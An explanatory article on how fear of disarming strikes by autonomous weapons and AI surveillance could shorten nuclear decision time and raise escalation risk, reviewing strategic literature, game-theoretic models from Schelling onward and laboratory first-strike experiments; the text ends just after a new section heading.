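# Fear of a disarming strike by autonomous weapons: decision time, disinformation and nuclear escalation

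## Surprise attack, nuclear retaliation and autonomous weapons

Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if enough of the weapons, and of the people who would order their use, can survive the first attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability. A disarming strike aims to remove that capability by destroying an opponent's nuclear forces, or its means of commanding them, before the opponent can use them. No state has ever tried one against a nuclear-armed rival. Over roughly the past decade, though, several researchers have argued that autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence could make such a strike look possible, and that fear of it could make nuclear war more likely even if the strike itself would fail.

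The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* compares nuclear deterrence to a fist fight. If both sides can hit back, neither has much reason to throw the first punch. But a side that merely suspects it might lose its ability to hit back may hit first.

### How a nuclear force survives

A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, because a single missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads. States make such a strike harder by spreading their weapons across different kinds of launchers.

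Missiles in hardened underground silos can fire within minutes, but an opponent can map their fixed positions in peacetime. Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that more accurate weapons made silos vulnerable long ago, which is why the major powers came to rely on submarines and, in Russia and China, on missiles that travel by road. A mobile launcher survives if an opponent cannot track it for as long as a weapon takes to reach it. Bombers are easy targets on their airfields, but they can take off on a warning and, unlike ballistic missiles, can be called back. Submarines stay hidden at sea for weeks, and much of their value is that leaders who have them do not have to answer an attack at once. However, messages reach a submerged submarine slowly and with difficulty.

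Nuclear command and control connects these forces to the people who decide whether to use them. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, define it as the warning, communication and weapon systems, together with the analysts, operators and decision-makers, involved in ordering and executing nuclear strikes and in preventing unauthorised ones. The checks that prevent an unauthorised launch also slow an authorised one. An attacker who cannot find every missile may instead target commanders and their radio links. Some of those links also serve conventional military operations. This sharing of bases, sensors or communications by nuclear and conventional forces is called entanglement. Because of it, an attack on a satellite meant only to hamper conventional forces can look like the start of an attack on nuclear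 forces.

### Stability, haste and escalation

Strategic stability is the broad condition in which rivals deter one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a perceived balance under which war comes only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Crisis stability, its narrowest part, exists when neither side in a crisis gains enough from striking first to want to do so. It depends on the first-strike advantage, which is the difference between the outcome of striking first and the outcome of being struck first.

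Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote an older definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of Congress. In 1985 the office classed weapons as destabilising if they would add significant incentives to start a nuclear attack in a crisis, and especially to attack "before there is much time to collect reliable information". A weapon can meet this definition without making anyone more aggressive if it makes waiting more dangerous.

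Many writers use "first-strike stability" as another name for crisis stability, while Geist and Lohn reserve it for protection against an attack out of the blue. The distinction matters because a threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best guard against surprise attack in peacetime but is extremely dangerous in a crisis, when forces are moving and signals are unclear.

Preemption means striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike. Preventive war means attacking when no strike is imminent, to stop a rival from gaining some future capability. The literature uses the two terms loosely. In explaining stability, Horowitz refers to pressure to launch a "preventive" strike and, two sentences later, a "preemptive" one. The fear of a disarming strike is mostly relevant to preemption, because it depends on the belief that an attack may come within hours or minutes.

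Decision time is the number of minutes between a credible warning of attack and the last moment at which an order to respond can still take effect. A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land, 10 to 30 minutes later by Altmann and Sauer's figures. This policy does not help if the state fails to identify a real attack in time, and it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. A state can also use pre-delegation, giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in case an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. The Soviet Perimetr system reportedly worked on a related principle. Geist and Lohn recount that Soviet planners seem to have rejected a fully automatic version in favour of one that would pass launch authority to officers in the field.

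Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state never intended the act, for example because of a malfunction, a human error or a unit out of control. A drone that strays over a border because its navigation failed fits this description. Escalation is inadvertent when the state intended the act but did not know that it crossed an opponent's red line. A navy risks this when it sends a drone to follow a rival's missile submarine and considers the mission routine. Maas and colleagues use "inadvertent" differently, to mean nuclear use based on incorrect information.

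### Autonomous weapons and the technologies around them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows a 2012 US Defense Department directive, and its scope is open to dispute. Altmann and Sauer exclude "automatic" systems, such as shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because these repeat programmed actions in a fairly controlled setting. They reserve "autonomous" for machines that operate over long periods in open, changing surroundings, and wrote in 2017 that no such weapons were operational yet. A survey from the same year, cited by Maas and colleagues, used a broader definition and counted 49 deployed systems that could attack targets without an operator. Weapons closer to Altmann and Sauer's definition may have been used since then. Maas and colleagues also mention a 2021 UN report which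 suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya with no human in control.

Discussions of nuclear risk often confuse autonomous weapons with other technologies. A person chooses a remotely piloted drone's target over a radio link, so the drone is not autonomous, even if it has some AI on board. In November 2020, assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun whose operator was more than 1,000 miles away. The gun's software reportedly corrected for a delay of over a second and a half, but a human still chose the target and fired. Militaries want to remove the human from this loop partly to eliminate the delay and partly so that an enemy has no control link to jam or hijack.

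AI surveillance finds things but does not attack them. It includes software that searches satellite images for missile launchers or combines readings from many sensors into one picture. AI decision aids advise commanders or leaders on what is happening and what to do about it, but do not find or attack things themselves. Their characteristic danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

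These differences matter for nuclear risk because a disarming strike would need both surveillance to locate the launchers and weapons to reach them in time, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. Geist and Lohn's study, one of the founding texts of the argument, deals mainly with tracking, targeting and machine advisers, and much less with conventional weapons that fire on their own. A single machine can also fall into more than one category. An underwater drone that trails a submarine is a surveillance device until somebody arms it, and the submarine's owner may have no way of telling whether it is armed. Maas and colleagues similarly argue that a defender may take machines loitering near its nuclear forces for scouts sent ahead of a first strike, even if they are there only to monitor.

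### The argument as a chain

Put together, the argument has five links.

1. Autonomous systems seem able to disarm a nuclear state. The introduction to a 2026 journal roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the combination that people fear: AI-driven surveillance, swarms of stealthy long-range autonomous vehicles and very fast munitions, which together put even mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk. Since none of these weapons need be nuclear, an attacker might also hope that the victim would hesitate to answer with nuclear weapons.
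2. The target fears sudden loss. A state that watches its forces become vulnerable over ten years can build new ones. A state that thinks they could disappear in an afternoon cannot.
3. It shortens its decision time or loosens control. It might adopt launch on warning, pre-delegate authority or lower its threshold for nuclear use.
4. Errors and ambiguous acts become more likely to trigger nuclear use. With fewer minutes, there is less chance of discovering that a sensor has failed. With more people authorised to fire, one person's misjudgement counts for more.
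5. Disinformation and threats feed the fear. Forged evidence of an impending attack, or a leader's public boast about a new weapon, can make the danger seem closer than it is. Maas and colleagues add that a murkier information environment would give a third party openings to push two rivals into war, which they call catalytic escalation.

Disinformation and threats can raise the fear of sudden loss at any point in a crisis, so they act more as pressure on the earlier steps than as a final step.

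Most of the chain depends on a state's fear that its rival can disarm it, whether or not the rival can. Geist and Lohn write that a tracking and targeting system needs only to seem capable to be destabilising, and they suggest that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than a working one. A possible reason, given by one school of opinion in their study, is that algorithms that barely work would alarm adversaries and could then fail if used. A state could also keep a real disarming capability secret, in which case it would cause no fear until it was used.

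Each step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. A government may conclude that its rival's drone swarms could never find its submarines. Or it may worry about the swarms but still trust that enough of its forces would survive. Horowitz treats this trust as the deciding factor and argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to put AI to dangerous uses in its nuclear forces. By that reasoning, the argument should apply most strongly to states with small or easily located arsenals.

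Fear of losing a deterrent can reduce the pressure to decide quickly as well as add to it. Geist and Lohn trace two Russian weapons, Status-6 and Sarmat, to worry about American power to destroy Russia's deterrent. Status-6 is a nuclear-powered torpedo that would cross the ocean on its own and strike the US coast after Russia had suffered a first strike. Whatever its other faults, such a weapon lets leaders wait. Sarmat adds to the pressure on decision time. It is a heavy missile in a vulnerable silo, and Geist and Lohn interpret the return to such missiles as a move towards launching during an attack instead of riding it out.

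Hasty procedures do not necessarily lead to error. Horowitz and colleagues expect that well-designed automation could give leaders more time and reduce accidents, and Horowitz acknowledges that governments might be more careful with AI because its risks are known. Disinformation also has to convince people who can check it against their own sensors and intelligence services.

Each step in this chain may be plausible, but the whole chain is less likely than any one of them. If each of the first four steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the one before it had happened, all four would happen about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures are only an illustration. Nuclear danger would remain even if one of the steps didn't happen. Altmann and Sauer recall that during the Cold War, missiles with several independently aimed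 warheads sharply raised fears of a first strike, and with them the pressure to launch on warning, without any AI. False alarms would still be dangerous today without autonomous weapons.

### Where the argument came from

In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The computers of that time could not do this, but Geist and Lohn, who describe the project, think advances in machine vision could now make it practical.

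Debate about autonomous weapons had centred on law and ethics: whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and who answers for its mistakes. Altmann and Sauer (2016) moved the discussion towards stability in a blog post, *Speed Kills*, and developed the case in an article the following year. Drawing on Cold War experience and the drones already in service, they argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily because much of the technology is commercial, set off an arms race because speed decides fights between machines, and make crises harder to control. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, and their conclusion is openly critical of the weapons. At about the same time, Leys complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that scholars had largely failed to explore the strategic effects of such weapons, especially in crises.

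Geist and Lohn's study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, shifted the emphasis from speed to survivability. It grew out of three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry. The participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability by 2040, but not on how or why. Their views are informed opinion, which is weak evidence of how frightened governments would behave. Geist later told a writer for the World Economic Forum that new AI capabilities could give people "itchier trigger fingers" even with humans still in charge.

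Horowitz published an article on the subject, *When Speed Kills*, in 2019. His talk on the same theme, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, covered arms races and the stability of deterrence, including the risk of escalation in wartime. His 2019 paper with Scharre and Velez-Green argued that fear for the second strike is a cause of automation as well as a result, because the states most worried about their deterrent are the most willing to tolerate brittle machines in their nuclear systems. Later writers have tended to neglect this point. It means that a loop can form in which one side's automation frightens the other into automating as well.

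Researchers on global catastrophic risk came to the nuclear question by asking whether killer drones could cause a worldwide disaster on their own. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger thought drones were more likely to add to global instability. Maas and colleagues, who examined the question in more detail, set the threshold at a million deaths across several regions. They doubted that swarms would reach it soon, partly because of a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 military attack drones in a decade. The war in Ukraine has since made that forecast obsolete. Their larger conclusion, which depends less on production figures, was that the potential for catastrophe is significantly higher where military AI intersects with nuclear weapons.

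Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, brought the argument into the debate over whether states should race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They name three ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons could knock out command systems or the nuclear weapons themselves, AI-based intelligence could reveal where the weapons are, and AI in military decision-making could make major wars more likely. They cite Horowitz's 2019 article on the threat to command systems, and Geist and Lohn on the power of mere impressions. The argument has thus spread partly by citation, so its appearance in several literatures does not amount to several independent confirmations. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage to provide the evidence for an empirical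 assessment.

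## How fear of a first strike can become a reason to strike

No government has launched nuclear weapons because it feared that a rival was about to do so. The evidence for this step of the argument therefore comes from mathematical models of two wary opponents and from experiments in which students can wipe out each other's earnings. Most of the models descend from *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, in which the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason each other into a war. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

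### The burglar and the payoff matrix

Schelling begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on.

Schelling first tried to write this spiral as an infinite series: the chance that the rival really wants to attack, the chance that the rival thinks the other side wants to attack, and so on. He gave this up because nothing in the situation generates the later terms, so someone would have to guess each one separately. Instead he gave each side a single number, P, the chance that it will attack even when attacking is against its own interests. P covers an irrational leader, a government that secretly prefers war, and an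 officer who launches the attacking force by mistake. Both sides know both values of P.

The payoff is 1 for peace and 0 for a war that both sides start at the same moment. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim.

| Payoff to one state | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 1 | −h |
| It attacks | h | 0 |

As long as h is below 1, neither side wants a war for its own sake. The only reason to attack is the risk that the other side will. If the rival holds back, which happens with probability 1 − P, a state that waited gets 1 instead of h, so waiting has gained it 1 − h. If the rival attacks, with probability P, the state gets −h instead of 0, so waiting has cost it h. Waiting is the better choice when

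(1 − P)(1 − h) > P × h

Multiplied out, the term P × h appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves Schelling's stability condition: P < 1 − h.

Suppose P is 0.2 for both sides and h is 0.5. If both governments decide to wait, the chance that neither attacks anyway is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance of accidentally surprising the rival and the chance of being surprised the same way cancel out, so waiting is worth 0.64. A deliberate attack is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so both sides wait.

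If h rises to 0.85 and nothing else changes, attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, which is more than 0.64. The limit on P drops from 0.5 to 0.15, which is below the actual P of 0.2. Both sides attack and end up with 0, although neither has become more hostile or more careless.

The parameter h measures how close a successful surprise attack comes to being as good as peace, though it is easy to misread as the share of missiles the attack would destroy. If both sides have secure second-strike forces, attacking first is hardly better than both sides attacking at once, so h is close to 0 and only near-certainty of attack would justify preemption. A disarming capability raises h. Whether swarms and AI surveillance could raise it in practice is a technical question, but governments act on what they believe h to be.

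The matrix assumes that both sides are equally able to disarm each other, which would not be true of, say, North Korea and the United States. Schelling also gives a more general rule for unequal opponents. A state should wait as long as the odds of an attack, P to 1 − P, are lower than the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly waiting. Suppose a state with a small arsenal gains nothing from surprise but could lose everything to it. If it attacks by mistake, it loses the whole value of peace, which is 1. When P is 0.2, the odds are one to four, so it should strike only if it would lose more than 4 by being caught waiting. That outcome would have to be more than four times as far below a simultaneous war as the war is below peace. If a crisis raises P to 0.5, the threshold falls from 4 to 1. A state can therefore have a reason to strike without any hope of gain,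 but only if its estimate of P is very high or it expects to fare very badly if caught waiting.

### Why a state might want to be worse at surprise

Even a well-planned attack may fail to surprise the victim. If both sides have the same chance, Q, of achieving surprise, the stability condition becomes P < 1 − Qh. With h at 0.85 and Q at 0.9, the victim has a one-in-ten chance of noticing in time. Attacking is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.61, and waiting is worth 0.64, so waiting is again the better choice. The limit on P rises to 0.235.

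Schelling concludes that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep their own padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until both have one.

This can work even if only one side does it. Take h = 0.85 and P = 0.2 again, with surprise certain for both, so that both attack and get 0. If one state cuts its own chance of surprise to two in three, its rival has less to lose by waiting, and both prefer to wait. The state that weakened itself can then expect about 0.59, compared with about 0.69 for its rival and the 0 it would get if both attacked.

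In another of Schelling's examples, h is 0.5 and the rival has a 60 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason. Waiting brings an average of 0.1 (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5). Attacking brings 0.2 if the state can achieve surprise, so it attacks. Without surprise, attacking would bring 0 and the state would do better to wait, so its decision to attack, which looks like self-defence, depends partly on what it gains by winning.

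All of this requires the rival to see the limitation. A treaty inspector can count bombers at an airfield, but it is much harder to show that an underwater drone carries no weapon, or that a swarm's software will not allow it to attack missile launchers.

### Why fear between calculating players does not build up

Schelling looked for the gradual process that people who write about spirals of fear usually imagine, in which a small suspicion on one side feeds a larger one on the other, but did not find it for players who calculate. When both values of P are below the limit, both sides can see that neither has sufficient reason to attack. Neither then has reason to fear a preemptive attack, or the other side's fear of one, and the original 20 per cent risk stays at 20 per cent. If either value is over the limit, even slightly, both sides attack and the risk becomes certainty.

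The more reliable state can be the one that starts the war. Suppose h is 0.5, and one state has a P of 0.8 and the other a P of 0.2. The unreliable state would still prefer joint restraint, because its rival is fairly safe. But waiting is too dangerous for the reliable state, so it attacks, and the unreliable state, knowing this, attacks too.

Schelling checked the result by letting the players move in turn, with each turn representing another round of "he thinks that I think". Working backwards from the last turn, he found that either the first player attacks at once or nobody attacks. Adding more rounds of suspicion made no difference as long as the overall risk of irrational attack stayed the same.

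If this is right, a gradual loss of security may give little warning. With P at 0.2, a new weapon that raises h from 0.5 to 0.75 changes nobody's decision, but a further rise to 0.81 produces war.

The result depends on the players calculating and knowing each other's P. Schelling also considers players who don't. If the householder shoots from nerves, and gets more nervous as the burglar does, each man's fright does raise the chance that the other will fire. A government that decides by vote can behave the same way, because its members tolerate different levels of threat and more of them vote to attack as it grows. He also shows that false alarms from an imperfect warning system can bring back the gradual spiral even between entirely rational governments.

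### Crises in which a government can back down

Schelling's players can only attack or wait, but in most crises a government can usually end the crisis by giving up what is in dispute, such as a city or an island. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, reconsidered the theory for a world in which even a successful first strike would bring terrible retaliation, so a government would strike first only if every alternative seemed worse. Powell studied crises that stay completely stable even though striking first has advantages, and concluded that the traditional theory focuses too narrowly on those advantages, which are only one of several conditions that must combine before a crisis becomes dangerous.

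His book chapter, *Stability and the lack of control* (2009), states the strongest form of the result. In a large class of games with two superpowers, the probability of a general nuclear exchange is exactly zero, even though striking first has significant advantages.

A frightened government can back down instead of attacking or waiting. If backing down would end the crisis, a government that expects an attack will strike only if it thinks defeat in the crisis is worse than nuclear war. Its rival can work this out too, and so has less need to strike first. On Schelling's scale, even a humiliating concession worth 0.3 is much better than the 0 that both sides get when both attack.

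This reasoning fails if the concession would not stop the attack. A leader who believes that the enemy has already ordered a strike gains nothing by surrendering an island. And if the rival keeps its ability to carry out a disarming strike, a government that gives way today would face the same threat next year, and the rival would know that pressure works.

More nuclear powers make stability harder to guarantee. Powell calls how likely war must look before a first strike seems justified the "threshold of inevitability". He shows that a crisis among M superpowers is completely stable if this threshold is higher than (M − 1)/M. To meet this condition, the threshold must be above two-thirds for three powers, such as the United States, Russia and China, and above eight-ninths for nine. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a crisis that does not meet it may still end peacefully. The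 limit of 1 − h in Schelling's matrix plays roughly the same role, and it falls as h rises.

Governments are also tempted to exploit the possibility that a rival will back down. Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling wrote about stability while also recommending ways to coerce an enemy by making war more likely. In a 1961 memo to President Kennedy on the Berlin crisis, Schelling argued that the point of any nuclear use would be to raise the enemy's sense of risk. A government that follows this advice deliberately raises its rival's estimate of P. Gavin also thinks that Schelling and his contemporaries relied on a simplistic reading of the history of surprise attack.

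Theorists can start from fairly similar assumptions and conclude either restraint or preemption. In the two enlarged models of escalation in *Crisis stability games* (1993), the result depends on how the game is set up and on the values given to the outcomes. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, warns that the relative stability of the later Cold War may be a poor guide to crises involving new nuclear states.

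### What private information changes

In the models above, both sides know how much the other values peace. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models what happens when they are slightly unsure of this. In each period, two armed groups decide whether to stay peaceful or attack. A group gets F if it launches a surprise attack, S if it is the victim of one, and W if both attack together. V is the value of lasting peace.

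The model separates two motives for war. The predatory motive, F − V, is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. The preemptive motive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking an opponent who is attacking anyway. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, it can last whenever V is at least as large as F, and the preemptive motive has no effect. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then give each side its own slightly blurred estimate of the value of peace. For equally armed sides, peace now lasts only if

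F + (W − S) < V

This holds even when the blur is extremely small, because a government whose estimate falls on the borderline between peace and war has to allow for a roughly even chance that its rival's estimate falls on the side of war. It has reason to stay peaceful only if peace is worth the risk at those odds. Governments just above the borderline have to worry about the ones on it, those slightly higher have to worry about them in turn, and so on.

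With Schelling's payoffs, F is h, W is 0, S is −h and V is 1, so the condition becomes 2h < 1. His stable example, with h at 0.5, is now exactly at the threshold. With h at 0.85, peace collapses even if P is zero and nobody ever attacks irrationally or by mistake.

In the same model, a weapon can make war both less attractive and more likely. Suppose peace is worth 10, a surprise attack 6, a simultaneous war 3 and being attacked by surprise 1. The left-hand side of the condition is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8, which is less than 10, so peace holds. Now suppose a new weapon makes every kind of war worse, and the payoffs fall to 5, 2 and −4. The attacker gets less, but the left-hand side rises to 5 + 2 + 4 = 11, which is more than 10, so peace fails. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that the dangerous weapons are those that hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. They expect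 nuclear weapons to have the opposite effect once arsenals are large, because destruction is then so complete that it hardly matters who fired first. Autonomous weapons would undo this effect if they let the attacker escape nuclear retaliation.

In the model, inequality always makes peace harder if the two sides know each other's values, because the stronger side is more tempted to attack. When that information is private, inequality can make peace easier, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side, which would lose either way, has little to gain from launching one. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unattractive. Small nuclear states fit the model badly. A country with 20 missiles might destroy several cities if it fired first and none if it waited, so the difference between going first and going second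 could be very large for its leaders.

### When fear provokes and when it restrains

Fear of an aggressive rival makes some people arm themselves and others keep out of the way. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, worked out when to expect each response. In their model, two states share a disputed territory, and each can challenge the other by irrevocably committing to seize more of it. If only one state challenges, the other can concede or fight, but if both challenge, they fight.

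When conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, a state that expects a challenge is more likely to issue one itself. Economists call such actions strategic complements, and Schelling's householder and burglar are in this situation. When conflict is very damaging, a state that expects a challenge is more likely to hold back, and the actions are strategic substitutes. Aggression then comes from a lack of fear, because the challenger expects the other side to give way. Baliga and Sjöström think much of the Cold War looked like this. They also find that making conflict more damaging can make it more likely, because it encourages governments to gamble that the other side will make concessions.

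Nuclear war is about as destructive as conflict can be, so on this account fear should mostly restrain states. But Baliga and Sjöström note in a footnote that their result assumes a state that holds back can always avoid a fight by conceding. If states feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, and war was very destructive and striking first gave a large advantage, fear could provoke them to strike instead. The effect of autonomous weapons therefore depends largely on how they are used. A drone swarm that gathers at a disputed border is a challenge that the other side has time to answer by conceding, but once a swarm is on its way to missile launchers, conceding can no longer prevent a fight. Baliga and Sjöström's earlier work suggests that in the second kind of situation, hawkish outsiders can also set off a spiral of fear by sending inflammatory messages.

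Fear of nuclear preemption may also stop a crisis from starting. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, built a model in which the incentive to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects of the other. In the model, stronger incentives for a nuclear first strike sharply reduce the probability of conventional war. This suggests that a destabilising weapon could, overall, lead to fewer but more dangerous crises.

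### Striking first in the laboratory

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether people will attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain by attacking. The experiment gave each of two players 1,500 yen and a button. If neither pressed it within a minute, both kept the money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and the ability to press. An attacker therefore always ended up with 1,400 yen, 100 less than if neither player had pressed.

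Almost half of the players attacked. Some might have done so out of spite, to finish ahead of the other player, so the experimenters ran a version in which only one player had a working button. That player could still attack out of spite but had no attack to fear, and only one out of 26 pressed the button. This comparison is the best experimental evidence that fear alone can make people attack.

Members of the original team later repeated the game with different stakes. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) halved the damage to 500 yen in a game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan, and the attack rate fell to 19.3 per cent. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) set the damage at 400 yen out of 500, and about 40 per cent of individuals attacked each other.

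We can put these payoffs on Schelling's scale. If both players press, each has an even chance of being faster, so a mutual attack in the original game is worth 950 yen on average. Peace is worth 550 yen more than a mutual attack, and a successful attack is worth 450 yen more, so h is 450/550, or about 0.82. The same calculation works for the other two games.

| Experiment | Peace / attacker / victim (yen) | h | Limit on P (1 − h) | Share who attacked |
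|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 / 1,400 / 500 | 0.82 | 0.18 | almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 / 900 / 500 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 19.3% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 / 400 / 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | about 40% |

In the original game, enough players attacked to make attacking the right choice. In the Hokkaido follow-up, only about one player in five attacked, well below the limit of one in three, so attackers lost money on average. Attacks did not rise steadily with h across the three experiments, which also differed in their procedures and participants. In each experiment, some players attacked and others did not, as one would expect if players have to guess each other's P, so none produced the all-or-nothing outcome of Schelling's theory.

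Governments decide in groups, and Mifune and colleagues tested how groups behave by having teams of three play against individuals or other teams. Teams facing a single person attacked about twice as often as lone players facing each other. The researchers had expected more attacks against teams, because people tend to see teams as more aggressive. One possible reason for the result is that a team had more to lose, since a successful attack on it cost each of its three members 400 yen. Another is that the teams, though stronger, wrongly expected the individual to strike first out of fear.

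National rivalry seems to matter as well. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries describes the same game played by 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. But arbitrary labels were not enough to create fear when the Hokkaido experimenters divided students by their taste in paintings. Those students attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate.

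A one-off game gives players no chance to build trust. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a first-strike game in which two players earned money over many rounds and either could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost all past earnings and most future ones, and could never strike back. Abbink and de Haan found no sign of pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. Mutual trust made players considerably less hostile. Fear led as many as 80 per cent of players to strike, according to the later paper *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019).

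That later paper added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, players could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket", called a token in the instructions, and for $1.50 they could try to deactivate their opponent. The player with more rockets could do so safely, but if the two had equal numbers, a strike destroyed both, so equality worked like mutual second-strike capability. Giving one player a permanent head start of half a rocket made strikes much more common. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that inequality can keep the peace, but their model requires the weaker side to keep enough force to make a strike unattractive. In the experiment, even a small advantage let a player disarm the other without retaliation.

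In the experiment, strikes were much rarer when the players' stockpiles were hidden from each other. Without that information, a player couldn't tell whether an attack would succeed or be suicidal. AI surveillance would remove this kind of uncertainty, and the experiment suggests that the world may be more violent if all sides can count each other's launchers, at least when the numbers are unequal. Trade between the players also reduced the risk of a strike, though it did not necessarily prevent an arms race.

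*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied fear of a distant threat, using a game that removed the fear of imminent attack by allowing only one player, the declining power, to start a war. Two players bargained twice, each time over a prize worth 1, and the rising power would be much stronger in the second round. A war gave the winner both prizes and cost each side C. If the declining power's chance of winning now is w, in theory it should fight whenever 2w − C is greater than 1, because the rising power can offer at most the whole first prize and cannot be held to a promise about the second. With w at 0.8 and C at 0.3, fighting is worth 1.3, so no offer is good enough. If C rises to 0.7, fighting is worth only 0.9, and a generous offer can prevent war.

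The students did fight less when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could make binding promises, when they could chat beforehand and when they met repeatedly. But the differences were much smaller than in the theory, which predicts a sharp switch between war and peace. Very high costs of fighting almost eliminated war if the rising player made a large enough first offer. This is encouraging for nuclear rivals, who would lose the most from war. The results also suggest that losing the deterrent slowly, which leaves time to negotiate, is safer than losing it suddenly.

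### Students playing for money and governments facing war

These experiments can show that fear is enough to cause an attack without greed or hatred. Because they changed one thing at a time, they can also show whether secrecy, inequality or communication makes attacks more or less likely. They can't be used to estimate how often governments would attack, because a rate of 19 or 50 per cent depends on the payoffs, the instructions and the participants. The players in the Hokkaido experiment were anonymous, stood to lose about five dollars and would never be held accountable for their choices.

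The button games also assume that a perfect disarming strike is possible, which is in dispute. The first player to press is completely safe from retaliation, and both players know it. A nuclear attacker could never be so sure, since even one submarine might survive. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people behave when they believe in a perfect disarming strike than of whether governments would come to believe in one.

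The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of haste. Players in the team experiment had five minutes to decide before the game began, and nearly everyone who attacked did so within the first second of play. Mifune and colleagues noted that time pressure might increase the emotional effect of fear, but they did not test this.

National leaders have advisers, intelligence reports and direct lines to their opponents, and they may be much more cautious about nuclear war than a student is about losing a few hundred yen. They may also be worse at calculating. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, wrote scenarios in which a leader might plausibly decide on a first strike, and compared them with psychological research on common errors of judgement. In most of the scenarios, the leader acted more from desperation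 and fatalism than from calculation, having come to believe that total war was inevitable and imminent, or that going first was the only chance of survival, however small. Davis admits that nobody can validate such models empirically.

In Schelling's terms, this leader has let P rise to nearly 1, so almost any advantage in going first is enough reason to strike. Davis expected people in a crisis to give too much weight to the worst case and to resist new information that did not fit their beliefs. But he thought political leaders were seldom overawed by technical military calculations, and he wanted their staffs to keep reminding them that even a first strike could not save their own country. He worried more that a government under threat might hand part of the decision to military commanders, who might have poorer information and might see their job mainly as completing the mission.

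## Whether autonomous systems could destroy a nuclear force

The students in the button-pressing experiments knew that a successful first strike would leave their opponent helpless. A government planning a disarming strike would have to work out whether attacking its rival's submarines, missile launchers and bombers would do the same, without being able to rehearse the real attack.

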